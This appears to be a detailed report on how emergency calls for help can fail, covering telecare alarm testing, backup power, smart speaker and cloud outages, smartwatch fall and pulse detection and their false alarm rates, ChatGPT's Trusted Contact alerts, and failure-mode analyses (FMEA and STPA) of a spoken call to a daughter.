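1. Every few seconds or minutes, the alarm sends a short signal, or heartbeat, to a management platform, a website where the telecare provider can see the state of its alarms.
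2. If the heartbeats stop for an agreed time, the platform alerts the provider.
3. The alarm also makes a test call to the monitoring centre, without any speech. The interval can be anything from one minute to one day, and TSA recommends one day.
4. The centre's system answers automatically. At least once a day, it lists the alarms that have not made a successful test call in the past 24 hours.
5. Every month, the provider tests the voice connection with the user.

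All of these are necessary because a heartbeat shows only that the alarm has power and can reach the management platform. The monitoring centre is often on a different system, so an alarm could send regular heartbeats but be unable to reach the centre, much as Optus customers could make ordinary calls but not reach 000. The test call checks the route to the centre but not the microphone.

CENELEC's *Alarm systems* (2021), the European standard for these connections, takes its limits on checking intervals from a more general alarm standard. TSA's figures show how the choice of interval matters in practice. If an alarm makes a test call at noon each day and its connection fails at a random moment, the first missed test will come 12 hours later on average.

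| Time between checks | Average time to first missed check | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days, as on analogue lines | 14 days | 28 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |

If the connection fails once a year and the woman falls at a random time, monthly checks leave a 3.8% chance (14 days out of 365) that she falls during a fault nobody could yet have noticed. Daily checks reduce that to 0.14%, but she remains unprotected until somebody acts on the missed check. If the centre produces its list once a day, at a time unrelated to her alarm's test, the list adds another 12 hours on average. A provider that relied on the daily test alone would take 24 hours on average to learn of the fault, and up to 48.

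The fallback connection also needs testing. For an alarm with two routes, TSA's minimum is a daily test of the main one, though it recommends testing both where possible. A provider that follows only the minimum could have a customer whose SIM stopped working months ago, and the fault could go unnoticed until her broadband failed and she needed the SIM.

### Who acts on a missed check

TSA makes the telecare service provider responsible for following up missed test calls. The provider may be a council, a housing association or a private company. TEC Quality's *TEC Monitoring*, a set of requirements for monitoring centres, includes a process for finding alarms that have failed to connect and contacting their users. In *Supply Sector/Solutions Provider*, TEC Quality also expects equipment suppliers to train providers to set the heartbeat and its alerts correctly.

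If a user's alarm and home phone share an internet line that fails, the provider can't reach her by landline either. It needs a mobile number, a relative or neighbour with a key, or someone who can visit, and has to collect these details before a fault occurs. Staff also have to deal with emergency calls first, as TSA reminds them, so a storm that cuts off hundreds of alarms could leave nobody free to check on the users.

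The telecare company Progress Lifeline had staff phone about 1,000 tenants a month to ask them to test their alarms, then replaced them with an automated system. In a recent round, 60% of users responded. Of those, 77% made a test call and 23% reported a problem with their equipment. For every 1,000 people called, that would be about 460 tests and 540 people to follow up, 140 because they reported a problem and 400 because they did not respond. Some of those who did not respond were probably out or busy, but the company can't assume that their alarms work, so it would be sensible for staff to phone them.

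Telling the user that the connection is lost is just as important, since she may be able to charge a mobile phone or ask a neighbour to look in. TSA notes that European standards require an alarm unit to monitor its connection and to indicate locally when it is unavailable. A spoken message would reach more users than a light on a base unit in the hall.

### Backup power duties

Ofcom requires British phone companies to provide at least an hour of free backup for customers who depend on their landline to call 999 in a power cut. In the charter, the largest companies promise to work towards longer backup but give no figure. As with uninterrupted access, the duty covers calls to 999 but not to a monitoring centre, although a battery that keeps the router running may also keep the alarm connected.

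CENELEC's *EN 50134-3:2012* requires a mains-powered alarm to run for 24 hours on its backup supply, plus 30 minutes with an alarm and conversation in progress.

In the United States, an FCC rule adopted in 2015 required home phone companies whose lines don't carry their own power to offer backup power at the customer's expense, first for 8 hours and from 2019 for 24. The rule was due to expire on 1 September 2025, so there now appears to be no such federal duty. The American backup had to last much longer than the British one, but a free one-hour battery protects more people than a 24-hour battery that few customers buy.

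A mobile connection avoids the router, but a long power cut can stop both mobile and broadband. Suppose each network is unavailable 1% of the time. If their faults were independent, both would be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If power cuts instead caused a fifth of each network's downtime and always hit both at once, both would be down about 0.2% of the time, or 18 hours a year. Adding a third network would hardly help if it depended on the same electricity. A bigger battery at the mobile mast would help a great deal, but only some British masts have backup power.

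### When a speaker loses power, internet or cloud

Amazon's Urgent Response needs power and internet, and the company warns that a storm can stop it by interrupting either, even briefly. Amazon suggests using the Alexa app on a mobile phone instead, and tells users to check that the device is working after a power cut. The woman who has fallen in the bathroom can do neither. A power cut at night also makes a fall more likely.

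A smart speaker can also fail when everything in the home is working. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, disrupted Alexa and many unrelated services. Some owners' speakers did not respond to requests, and other owners' alarms did not go off. Alexa went down again in July 2026, as Younker reported.

Outages like these are not rare. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google, Verizon and Cloudflare among the companies with the largest outages in the first seven months of the year. A survey it cites attributes 43% of incidents to networks and other computing infrastructure and about 30% to attacks, so better security alone would not prevent most of them.

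During a cloud outage the Wi-Fi is fine, so a speaker should also exchange heartbeats with the service that places its calls. Each type of fault also needs a different fallback:

| Fault | What still works on an ordinary speaker | What a call for help would need |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Nothing | A battery and a mobile connection, since the router is off too |
| Broadband failure | Microphone, loudspeaker and wake word | Speech recognition on the device and a mobile connection |
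| Cloud failure | The same, plus Wi-Fi | Speech recognition on the device and a calling service that doesn't use the failed servers |

A mobile connection doesn't solve the third problem if the speaker uses it only to reach the same broken servers. The speaker could avoid them by making an ordinary mobile call if it had stored the daughter's number.

### What can run on the device

The speaker already detects its wake word locally, and a small processor can also recognize a handful of phrases such as "help", "call Anna" and "stop". Without a connection, the speaker can still play a few stored spoken warnings, keep time for reminders and sound a siren. To make a mobile call, it also needs a modem, a SIM and a subscription.

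A siren needs no network, so it can work when every connection out of the house has failed. It depends on somebody being close enough to hear it and willing to come, which is reasonable to expect in a block of flats but not on a farm. It would also drown out any call that got through, so the speaker should pause it while dialling and stop it when someone answers.

Designers can borrow from the telecare industry to decide which functions should last longest. *The End-to-End Resilience of Technology Enabled Care Solutions* (Sadler, 2023) sets out TSA's limits on downtime for three types of service.

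| Type of service | Longest single interruption | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarms | 1 hour | 48 hours |
| Medication reminders and welfare calls | 4 hours | 72 hours |
| Wellbeing apps and health questionnaires | 12 hours | 96 hours |

These are minimum standards, and a service can earn a higher rating by cutting the longest interruption to its alarms to 20 or 10 minutes. The order is sensible, but an hour is a long time to lie on the floor, and Sadler himself cites an estimate that each hour there adds a day in hospital.

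The yearly limit on downtime also depends on the size of the service. The number of users, in thousands, multiplied by the hours of downtime must not exceed 480, so a service with 10,000 users may be down for 48 hours and one with 160,000 for only three. This limits the total number of emergency calls that fail. But it makes no sense from the woman's point of view, because she is in just as much danger during an outage whether her provider has 10,000 customers or 160,000.

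Adapted to a speaker, the ranking might look like this:

| Priority | Function | How long it should survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognizing a call for help and connecting it to a person | At least 24 hours, plus 30 minutes of talking |
| 2 | Announcing what has stopped working | As long as the calls |
| 3 | Siren | A few minutes of use, held in reserve |
| 4 | Medication reminders | As long as possible, since they use little power |
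| 5 | Lights, and the door lock for those who can't reach the door | Several hours |
| 6 | Music, shopping and general questions | The speaker can drop these at once |

The order affects how long the battery lasts. For example, a hypothetical speaker has a 20 watt-hour battery and needs 2 watt-hours for half an hour of calling. If it draws 3 watts with everything running, the remaining 18 watt-hours last six hours. If it only listens for a few phrases and stays on the mobile network, it draws 0.6 watts and they last 30 hours, which exceeds the standard for alarms.

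The speaker should tell the user when it makes this change: "The power is off. I can still call Anna, but I can't play music." It should also alert someone outside the house while it still can. Digital alarms already do this by sending the monitoring centre separate codes for a mains failure and a low battery, so staff have hours to arrange a visit before the alarm stops working.

Until speakers have such features, a household can keep both a pendant and a speaker. When Carole Brown's bed collapsed on her arm, her home alarm had no signal, but Alexa reached her doctor. The opposite could also happen, with the internet down and the alarm working. Having both offers much less protection if they depend on the same router, so the pendant should have its own SIM, and somebody should test it with the router switched off.

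## Alerts that smartwatches and ChatGPT send without being asked

A woman unconscious on the bathroom floor can't press the button on a pendant or ask a smart speaker to call her daughter. Some smartwatches can call for help if they detect a hard fall, a car crash or a loss of pulse. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to alert a friend or relative when a user talks about suicide. These alerts can get help to people who can't ask for it, but most automatic calls from watches and phones seem to be false alarms.

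### From a lost pulse to an emergency call

Google's Pixel Watch 3 and 4 shine light into the wrist and measure how much comes back, which varies with each heartbeat. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, and the instructions in Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025) describe what happens when the pulse seems to stop:

1. Detect. The watch registers a sudden large drop in the pulse signal while the arm is still.
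2. Check again. A machine learning model estimates how likely it is that the pulse has stopped. The watch then uses stronger light and extra sensors to look for a weak pulse. The background checks take up to 20 seconds.
3. Prompt. The watch vibrates and shows an "I'm OK" button for 15 seconds. A tap, a deliberate movement of the wrist or a returning pulse dismisses the prompt.
4. Count down. For another 20 seconds, the watch vibrates and plays a loud sound. Moving the wrist no longer works, and the wearer has to tap an X to cancel.
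5. Call. The watch calls the emergency number, through the phone or its own mobile connection.
6. Report. A recorded message tells the operator that the watch found no pulse and the wearer did not respond, and gives an approximate location.

Apple's devices follow a similar sequence. Apple says that if an Apple Watch wearer stays immobile for about a minute after a hard fall, the watch taps the wrist, sounds an alarm and tries to call emergency services. It can also message the wearer's emergency contacts. After an apparent car crash, an iPhone calls emergency services if nobody responds within 20 seconds, according to iMore's *iPhone 14's hapless Crash Detection feature tweaked in new iOS update*. Apple says the recorded message gives the coordinates and a search radius.

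The Pixel Watch places a call unless the wearer dismisses its prompt, whereas an ordinary confirmation requires a yes. This works well for most wearers. They dismissed more than 98% of the prompts in a sample of real use, according to the clearance summary from the US medical regulator, the FDA (2025). Without the prompts, there would be at least 50 times as many calls. The prompts delay a call by 35 seconds, which lowers the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by about 4–6%, based on Shah and Sunshine's figure of 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation.

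Failure to answer the watch's prompt is much weaker evidence of an emergency if the wearer could not have answered anyway. A man with quadriplegia may be unable to tap the screen or turn his wrist. Unless the watch finds his pulse again during the first prompt, a false alarm will become an emergency call. Figures from real use imply that an average wearer gets a prompt at least once every 18 months, and he might get them more often than that because the detector looks for stillness.

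### Testing the detector on people whose hearts had not stopped

A smartwatch study would need millions of person-years to record a few hundred volunteers' hearts stopping, so Google's team simulated the event instead. Nature published the work in 2025, and Shah and Sunshine describe it. The team first recorded the signal at the wrist in patients whose hearts doctors had briefly stopped to test implanted defibrillators. The signal looked much the same when a tourniquet cut off the blood supply to a healthy person's arm, so the team could use tourniquets to develop and test the detector.

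According to the FDA's summary, the validation involved 135 people in one study and 21 in another. In the larger group, the watch detected 69.3% of simulated losses of pulse (its sensitivity), or 64.5% after an adjustment for its performance when people also simulated a collapse. Specificity, measured here as the share of days without a false call, was 99.965%, which matches Google's report of one false call in 7.75 years (about 2,829 days) of combined wear.

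The watch therefore misses about a third of events even while it is being worn. If the wearer takes it off for eight hours a night, and an arrest is equally likely at any hour, the chance of detection falls to about 43%. A watch without its own mobile connection also can't make the call if the phone is out of range, as Rebecca found with her smartwatch when she fell.

The tests left out many of the people with the most reason to want the feature. Google says it has not tested the detector on people with cognitive impairment, reduced blood flow to the wrist or peripheral nerve conditions, and it does not intend the feature for people already known to be at high risk of sudden cardiac death. Demirel, Akay and colleagues (2026), in *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse*, note that Google's data remain private, so other researchers can't use them to check or improve the results.

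A dying heart may also stop the pulse more gradually than a tourniquet does. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an 82-year-old man with a severe brain haemorrhage. About 40 minutes after doctors withdrew life support, researchers put a Samsung watch on his wrist, with his family's consent. They ran their own detection program on the recording afterwards so that an alarm would not disturb the family.

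The program correctly identified the arrest. His average blood pressure had fallen to 9 mmHg by then, but the watch still showed faint pulses about 30 times a minute. The alarm would therefore have come slightly before his circulation stopped completely. van den Beuken and colleagues consider this the right time, because waiting for the last pulse would waste minutes in a patient doctors could save. A more sensitive threshold would cause more false alarms in people with a weak signal.

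The case shows that a consumer watch can record a spontaneous arrest well enough to detect it. It doesn't validate the Pixel Watch, which uses different software. The man's pulse faded over about three minutes, and the Pixel's first check, which looks for a sudden large drop, might miss a decline that gradual. The case also provides little evidence about false alarms in people who cook, garden and sleep on their arms, because it involved one man lying still in intensive care.

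### False calls per million wearers

A very accurate detector can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm. Demirel and colleagues built a detector for loss of pulse that was up to 97.1% accurate in tests on 20 people, but it raised one false alarm an hour, or 24 a day for someone who never took it off. Their recordings contained no pulse for 1.4 hours out of about 20, whereas most people will wear a watch for years without their heart stopping.

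The Pixel Watch has three published rates of unintended calls. The validation study recorded one in 7.75 person-years. Shah and Sunshine report one in more than 21 person-years across two studies of everyday wear. The FDA's summary reports one call of any kind per 75 person-years of real use.

The share of calls that are real also depends on how often wearers' hearts stop. Shah and Sunshine's remark about millions of person-years suggests very roughly 100 cases a year per million wearers. Athletech News gives a higher figure of more than 356,000 deaths a year from cardiac arrest outside US hospitals, or about 1,000 per million people. This rate is probably too high for these wearers, because it includes people with known heart disease. The table uses both rates and assumes that the watch detects 64.5% of cases.

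| Rate of unintended calls | Calls a year from a million wearers | Share real, at 100 cases a year | Share real, at 1,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 7.75 person-years | 129,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| One in 21 person-years | 48,000 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 75 |
| One in 75 person-years | 13,000 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 21 |

The first row is very uncertain because it is based on a single call. The FDA's 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 99.804% to 99.999%, which would mean about 3,700 to 715,000 false calls a year. The last row is the best guide to actual use, though the summary omits how many people or years the sample covered.

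The calls may be worthwhile even if only one in 210 is real. Shah and Sunshine report that in the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a witnessed cardiac arrest, compared with 4% for an unwitnessed one. At the lower event rate, about 50 of a million wearers would have an unwitnessed arrest each year, and the watch would detect 32. If detection raised each person's chance of survival by the full 16 percentage points, about five more people would survive, or one for every 2,600 or so calls. At five minutes a call, operators would spend about 215 hours per life saved, which seems worthwhile. It would be much less so if every call sent out an ambulance.

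The estimate of five lives is also optimistic, because a witness can start chest compressions immediately, while a watch can only call someone who has to travel. A reporter for STAT (2025) imagined collapsing alone while making toast and doubted anyone would arrive in time. Sunshine replied that somebody in the next room or asleep in the same bed could often hear the alarm. The reporter came round to "why not?", but for a person who lives alone, help may still not arrive in time.

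### Calls from ski slopes and a mug of tea

These calls would hardly be noticeable if they were spread evenly across the United States. If ten million wearers each made one call every 75 years on average, each of the country's 6,000 emergency call centres would get about 22 more calls a year. But false alarms can cluster in a few places, as they did after Apple added crash detection to the iPhone 14 in 2022.

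Phones and watches have registered skiers' falls as car crashes and automatically alerted emergency services. In one December weekend, the call centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic crash notifications from four ski areas, according to MacRumors (2022). None involved an emergency. Digital Trends reported 134 false calls in about five weeks in a resort area of Nagano, Japan, mainly from iPhones, and 135 in about three weeks in another resort area in Gifu.

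The 71 calls came after Apple's first attempt to reduce false calls, a software update in November. MacRumors (2023) said it was unclear whether that update had helped. Apple made further changes in early 2023 and sent four employees to watch the Summit County operators work for a day. In its response, Apple said that the feature had saved several lives, but it did not publish counts of false calls before and after the changes.

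False alarms also have causes other than skiing. Fišer's *Seniorka z Česka utopila telefon v čaji. Ten okamžitě zalarmoval tísňovou linku* (2026) describes an older Czech woman whose phone fell into a mug of tea and reported an accident to the emergency line. Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025) reports that control centres in Bavaria put the false alarm rate for automatic calls above 90%. Operators there have to treat each call as real at first, phone back and check the location, even if nobody answers. In Britain, police chiefs complained of a "significant impact" on the number of calls they receive, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Watch emergency calls false positives slammed by UK police chiefs*.

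Automatic alerts from cars are somewhat more reliable. New models in the EU must have eCall, which phones 112 after a serious crash. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) also includes an estimate that the system could reduce road deaths by 5%. A third of eCall activations are real, which is far better than one in 210, partly because a crash hard enough to trigger the system is a stronger sign of danger than a weak signal from a smartwatch.

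Alarms for older people produce many false alerts too, whether a sensor or a person triggers them. *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds* reports 1,897 alarms from 147 people, and 22 of the alarms were real emergencies. Fourteen people went to hospital. In *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, users of Czech devices triggered 4,109 of 4,409 alarms by pressing a button. More than half of all alarms were accidental, and 16.6% needed the monitoring centre to intervene. A monitoring centre can handle this many false alarms because its staff expect them and know the users.

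Emergency services are often unprepared for these alerts. The Next Web (2019) reported that the European Emergency Number Association had complained that makers were adding emergency features without telling the services that would receive the alerts. In *Integrating smartwatch-based out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection into resuscitation systems*, volunteers who respond to nearby cardiac arrests said they expected to be less sure what they would find if a watch had raised the alarm, and thought the person might be harder to reach. They suggested training for these alerts and a choice about whether to receive them.

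### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

ChatGPT has only the conversation to work from, without the pulse readings a smartwatch takes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name another adult, such as a friend or relative, for the company to alert if the user seems to be in danger of suicide. The feature does nothing until that person accepts an invitation, which expires after a week.

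Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of serious danger. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin. Trained staff then review the conversation, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the staff agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app.

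The message says suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no quotations or transcript. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that the user will receive the warning before any conversation goes to the reviewers or any alert goes to the contact. It also says the feature is not an emergency service.

Staff decide whether to send the alert based on what the user has already written or said. Unlike the watch's prompt, this warning doesn't include a question. The alert isn't triggered by the user's silence, and OpenAI describes no "I'm OK" button that would stop it. This makes sense when the risk is suicide, because a person who intends to die may well answer that everything is fine.

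Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, says in OpenAI's announcement that naming someone in advance can make it easier to reach out while preserving the user's choice. He is a serious authority, but OpenAI consulted his organization on the feature and chose the quotation. The announcement doesn't say how many flags the staff reject or how many dangerous conversations the software misses, so nobody outside the company can make the calculation that Google's figures allow for the watch.

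### When an hour is too long

A person without a pulse loses 7–10% of their chance of survival each minute and has almost no chance after 10 to 14 minutes. Reviewing each alert for an hour before calling for help would make the Pixel Watch useless in this emergency, however many false calls it prevented. Google therefore relies on a 35-second prompt and leaves the rest of the checking to the emergency operator.

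Suicidal thoughts can last for days, and the words that express them are often ambiguous. A user may be quoting a song, writing a novel or describing how she felt ten years ago. Suppose that only one automatic flag in ten reflects real danger. Sending every alert at once would frighten nine families for each one it helped, and contacts would learn to ignore the messages. If 3 in 100 of the users in real danger would harm themselves within the hour, a review that took the full hour would come too late for those three. It would still be in time for the other 97. (These numbers are invented.)

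Someone who tells ChatGPT that she has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance. Her contact might not read an email until morning, and she could die in that time. ChatGPT also encourages users to contact emergency services or a crisis line when appropriate, but this helps only if they are willing and able to do so. If the conversation is her only way to reach help, an assistant that can place calls should offer to call emergency services itself.

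Fall alerts need a response sooner than alerts about suicidal thoughts, but they can usually wait longer than alerts about a stopped heart. Reviewing a fall alert for an hour could by itself leave someone on the floor long enough to count as a "long lie". A five-minute delay would rarely matter much, and it gives an agent time to speak through the device, listen for a reply and phone a neighbour. Agents who answer requests for help already work in a similar way. When a fall comes with no other sign of danger, these checks would spare the emergency services most of the false alarms.

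### Choosing the recipient

Pixel Watch wearers can't choose who the watch calls when it detects a stopped heart, because only the emergency services can treat one. A ChatGPT user chooses one Trusted Contact, so an alert won't go to a parent or husband she fears unless that person pressured her into naming them. But if the contact is on a plane, OpenAI has nobody else to notify, whereas Amazon's emergency service alerts up to 25 people. A second contact, notified only if the first did not respond, would reduce missed alerts without telling many more people.

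Alerts also place a burden on the trusted contact. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* says contacts are not responsible for the user's safety. If they can't reach the user, it advises them to try another way, ask someone else to check, and call the emergency services if the danger may be immediate. But the message gives no details of the conversation, so a contact cannot tell whether the user feels hopeless or has a plan for suicide that night, and the sample message includes no location. Users could reasonably choose in advance to let OpenAI share more, such as how urgent its reviewers think the situation is.

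The contact doesn't see the transcript, but this only partly protects the user's privacy, since OpenAI's reviewers can read the conversation. Some users will accept this in exchange for a chance of help. Others may stop talking to ChatGPT about suicide, and someone who is housebound and has nobody else to talk to would lose the most. Promising to warn users before any review helps, because a user who has received no warning knows that no one is reading the conversation for this purpose.

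Even after agreeing to the alerts, a user can remove the contact who receives them at any time, including during a crisis, and the danger may then go unreported. Making the choice irrevocable would prevent that, but few people would sign up for an arrangement they could never leave. Designers could offer an optional delay of a day or two before a removal takes effect. The delay would be a poor default, because a user may need to remove a violent partner immediately.

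Google's pulse detector is off until the wearer turns it on, whereas Apple turns on fall detection automatically for people who give their age as 55 or older. An opt-in feature misses people who never find the setting, and a person with dementia is unlikely to find it. A needless tap on the wrist does little harm, so automatic fall detection for older people seems justified. Reading private conversations and reporting them to a relative is much more intrusive, so OpenAI is right to require consent from both people.

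### Cancelling with the one channel that works

Cancelling the call during Google's countdown requires a tap on a small X, which a wearer who can speak but can't use his hands can't do. There is a good reason to require a tap, since wrist movement alone shouldn't cancel the call if a wife is shaking her unconscious husband. A spoken phrase that the wearer had chosen beforehand would also prevent this, because anyone who can say it almost certainly has a pulse.

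Google tells people who call emergency services by accident to stay on the line and explain the mistake to the operator, and MacRumors' *Apple Directs Users Not to Hang Up on Operators* (2023) reports similar advice from Apple. On the Pixel Watch, wearers must first tap a button to stop a recorded message that they cannot hear. A man with severe dysarthria may be unable to tap the button or explain the mistake, so a false alarm that most wearers would clear up in ten seconds could bring an ambulance crew to his home. The watch should play the message aloud so that he knows whom it has called, and let him use a sound or a switch to play a recorded reply such as "This was a mistake, I'm safe."

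Needless visits can do harm. Intego, which sells Mac security software, reports that a false crash alert in Canada led to a long helicopter search and had police going door to door in the supposed victim's neighbourhood. In the fall-sensor study, ten of the 55 emergencies the system triggered involved a locksmith, though the service called off some of those visits. A deaf woman who finds strangers in her hall may be terrified, and officers who don't know she is deaf may misread her failure to answer. She might well stop wearing the device after such a visit.

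Missed alarms leave less of a trace than false ones, because nobody files a report when a watch fails to send an alert. People whom a watch has helped do speak up. *Man credits Apple Watch with saving his life after collapsing at home* (Miller, 2026) reports one such case from Cincinnati. These stories show that automatic calls can work, but not how often they do. The control centres' complaints have the opposite bias, because operators see every false call and seldom learn who survived.

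People who depend on one channel should be able to set these trade-offs themselves. The woman with the speaker in her hall might want a fall alert to go to her daughter after 30 seconds of silence, and to an emergency call centre only if her daughter doesn't answer within two minutes. A needless call to her daughter does little harm, so the first wait can be short. She would need to agree to this while she is well, hear the speaker announce each step, and be able to stop it by voice from the floor.

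## Failure-mode analysis of one spoken call for help

The request "Call my daughter, I've fallen" can fail at any point between the woman speaking and her daughter hearing the message. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way to examine those points in order. For each part of a product or process, a team writes down how it could fail, what would happen as a result, and how anyone would notice.

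The current international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software and human actions, and IEC expects to leave it unchanged until 2029. *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021), SAE International's standard for the car industry, was first published in 1994. In mid-2026 SAE gave it "stabilized" status, which normally means SAE plans no more regular revisions.

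### Nine stages and how each can fail

This analysis assumes a better speaker than the woman probably owns. The speaker places calls over the home internet, has a backup battery and mobile connection, and recognizes a few phrases offline. She has chosen her daughter Anna as her first contact, her neighbour Tom as her second, and a monitoring centre as her third. The time limits are starting points that a manufacturer would have to test.

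| Stage | Failure | What she hears | How the system could notice | Response and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word | Her voice is too faint to wake the speaker | Nothing | A near match for the wake word, followed by more speech | Ask "Did you call me?" within 2 seconds, then listen for "help" for 15 |
| Recording | The speaker stops listening when she pauses after "Call my" | A reply to half a sentence | The transcript ends in "my" | Ask "Call who?" within 2 seconds and wait 10 |
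| Network | The home internet is down | Nothing, or a general apology | The servers don't respond | After 3 seconds, switch to the stored phrases and the mobile connection, and tell her |
| Transcription | "Daughter" becomes "doctor" | "Calling your doctor" | A low confidence score, or two recognizers that disagree | If either transcript contains "fallen" or "help", call Anna at once; otherwise ask "Do you need help?" and count 10 seconds of silence as yes |
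| Interpretation | The software texts "I've fallen" to Anna instead of calling her | "Message sent" | The request mentions a fall, but no call has started | Place the call after 5 seconds |
| Choice of contact | The contact list has Anna's old number | "Calling Anna" | No call to that number has succeeded for months | Try another number for Anna if nobody who knows her mother answers within 30 seconds |
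| Call set-up | The calling service accepts the request, but Anna's phone never rings | Nothing | No ringing signal comes back | Start a second call over the mobile connection after 10 seconds |
| Voicemail or no answer | Anna is asleep | Ringing, then a recorded greeting | The greeting and the beep | Leave a message that her mother has fallen, within 40 seconds |
| Spoken feedback | The volume is too low | Nothing, although the call is going through | The microphone barely picks up the speaker's own voice | Raise the volume and repeat the message within 5 seconds, without interrupting the call |

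In four of the nine rows, the woman may hear nothing, and in two others she hears "Message sent" or "Calling Anna", which sound like success.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply FMEA to AI systems in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They list 12 ways these systems fail, including overconfidence, tool timeouts and outdated memory, with the causes, warning signs and controls for each. They propose the method but do not test it on a product, and they leave out the scores that traditional FMEA uses to rank failures.

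### Severity, occurrence and detection

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how hospitals score failures. The team usually rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (how much harm it could do), occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice). Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number (RPN) of up to 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

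Here are three rows from the table with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker stops listening when she pauses | 5 | 9 | 6 | 270 |
| Anna's phone never rings | 9 | 3 | 10 | 270 |
| Voicemail answers | 9 | 8 | 2 | 144 |

The severity scores depend on who is calling for help. For an owner with a phone in her pocket, a call that never rings might have a severity of 2 and an RPN of 60. A team that considers only that owner will rank the fault near the bottom of its list.

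Critics have long objected to multiplying the scores. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the product of three ranks has no clear meaning. Shebl and colleagues point out that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible products, and that 24 combinations of scores produce 60.

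A cut-off recording delays the woman by a few seconds, while a call that never rings could leave her waiting for hours, yet both have an RPN of 270. Raising each occurrence score by one point would add 30 to the first RPN and 90 to the second. Voicemail ranks last of the three, even though it is severe and common, because the greeting is easy to detect. But detecting it helps her only if the assistant then does something useful.

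Quality Digest (2020) gives a similar example from manufacturing, where a defect that can kill a customer and one that causes minor annoyance both score 240. Older practice partly solved this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with "action priority", which engineers look up in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection (VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). Sorting the three rows in that order moves voicemail from last place to first.

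The same handbook has a new chapter on monitoring and system response, according to AIAG (2019), the American partner. The chapter suits a speaker well because the woman needs the device to catch a fault during her call, while carmakers traditionally scored detection by whether later tests would catch it.

A failure-mode analysis can rank only the failures that its team has listed, however good the arithmetic. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine incidents were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were doses that patients never received. The sample is small, but both teams missed the most commonly reported failure. Perhaps it is easier to imagine a wrong action than an omission. Few designers of smart speakers would have thought of older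 people saying "Alexis" instead of "Alexa", so they should start from recordings of real use.

### Harm when every part works

FMEA looks for parts that fail, but people can also be harmed when every part works as intended. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a rental company near the Washington state ferries that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When a ferry sailed, its motion triggered the device in the rental cars on board, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

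Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems. The analyst first names the loss to prevent and the hazard that could lead to it. Here, the loss is that the woman lies on the floor for hours, and the hazard is that she has asked for help and nobody is arranging it. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls what. The woman instructs the assistant, the assistant instructs the phone service, and the phone service reports whether the call has connected. The next step is to work out when each instruction would be unsafe.

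Leveson and Thomas give four ways, which they say cover every possibility:

| How an action can be unsafe | Example from the call for help |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The assistant calls nobody because it is waiting for her to say "yes" |
| It is wrong for the situation | The assistant calls her doctor's surgery at night |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant says help is coming before anyone has answered |
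| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant stops calling people once voicemail has answered |

The FMEA table misses the hazard in the last example, which is that Anna may sleep until seven without hearing the message. The table's voicemail row looks complete because the system notices the greeting and leaves a message, but the row doesn't cover what happens after that.

In the handbook's format, an unsafe action has a source, a type, the action itself, a context and a link to a hazard. The assistant (source) stops (type) calling contacts (action) when voicemail has answered and no person has (context), so nobody is arranging help (hazard). Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the true situation, not the controller's belief about it. The mistaken belief belongs in the next step, where the analyst looks for causes. In this case, the voicemail, the phone service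 and the assistant can all work as designed and still cause the error, because the phone service may report a call as answered when voicemail picks up, and the assistant then records a success.

One possible remedy is for the assistant to say "Press 1 if you can help" when the call is answered, since a recorded greeting won't trigger a keypress.

The assistant can also make the opposite error and keep calling for too long. If it redials Anna continuously, she may get a busy signal when she wakes up and calls back. It should therefore leave gaps between attempts and answer her call automatically.

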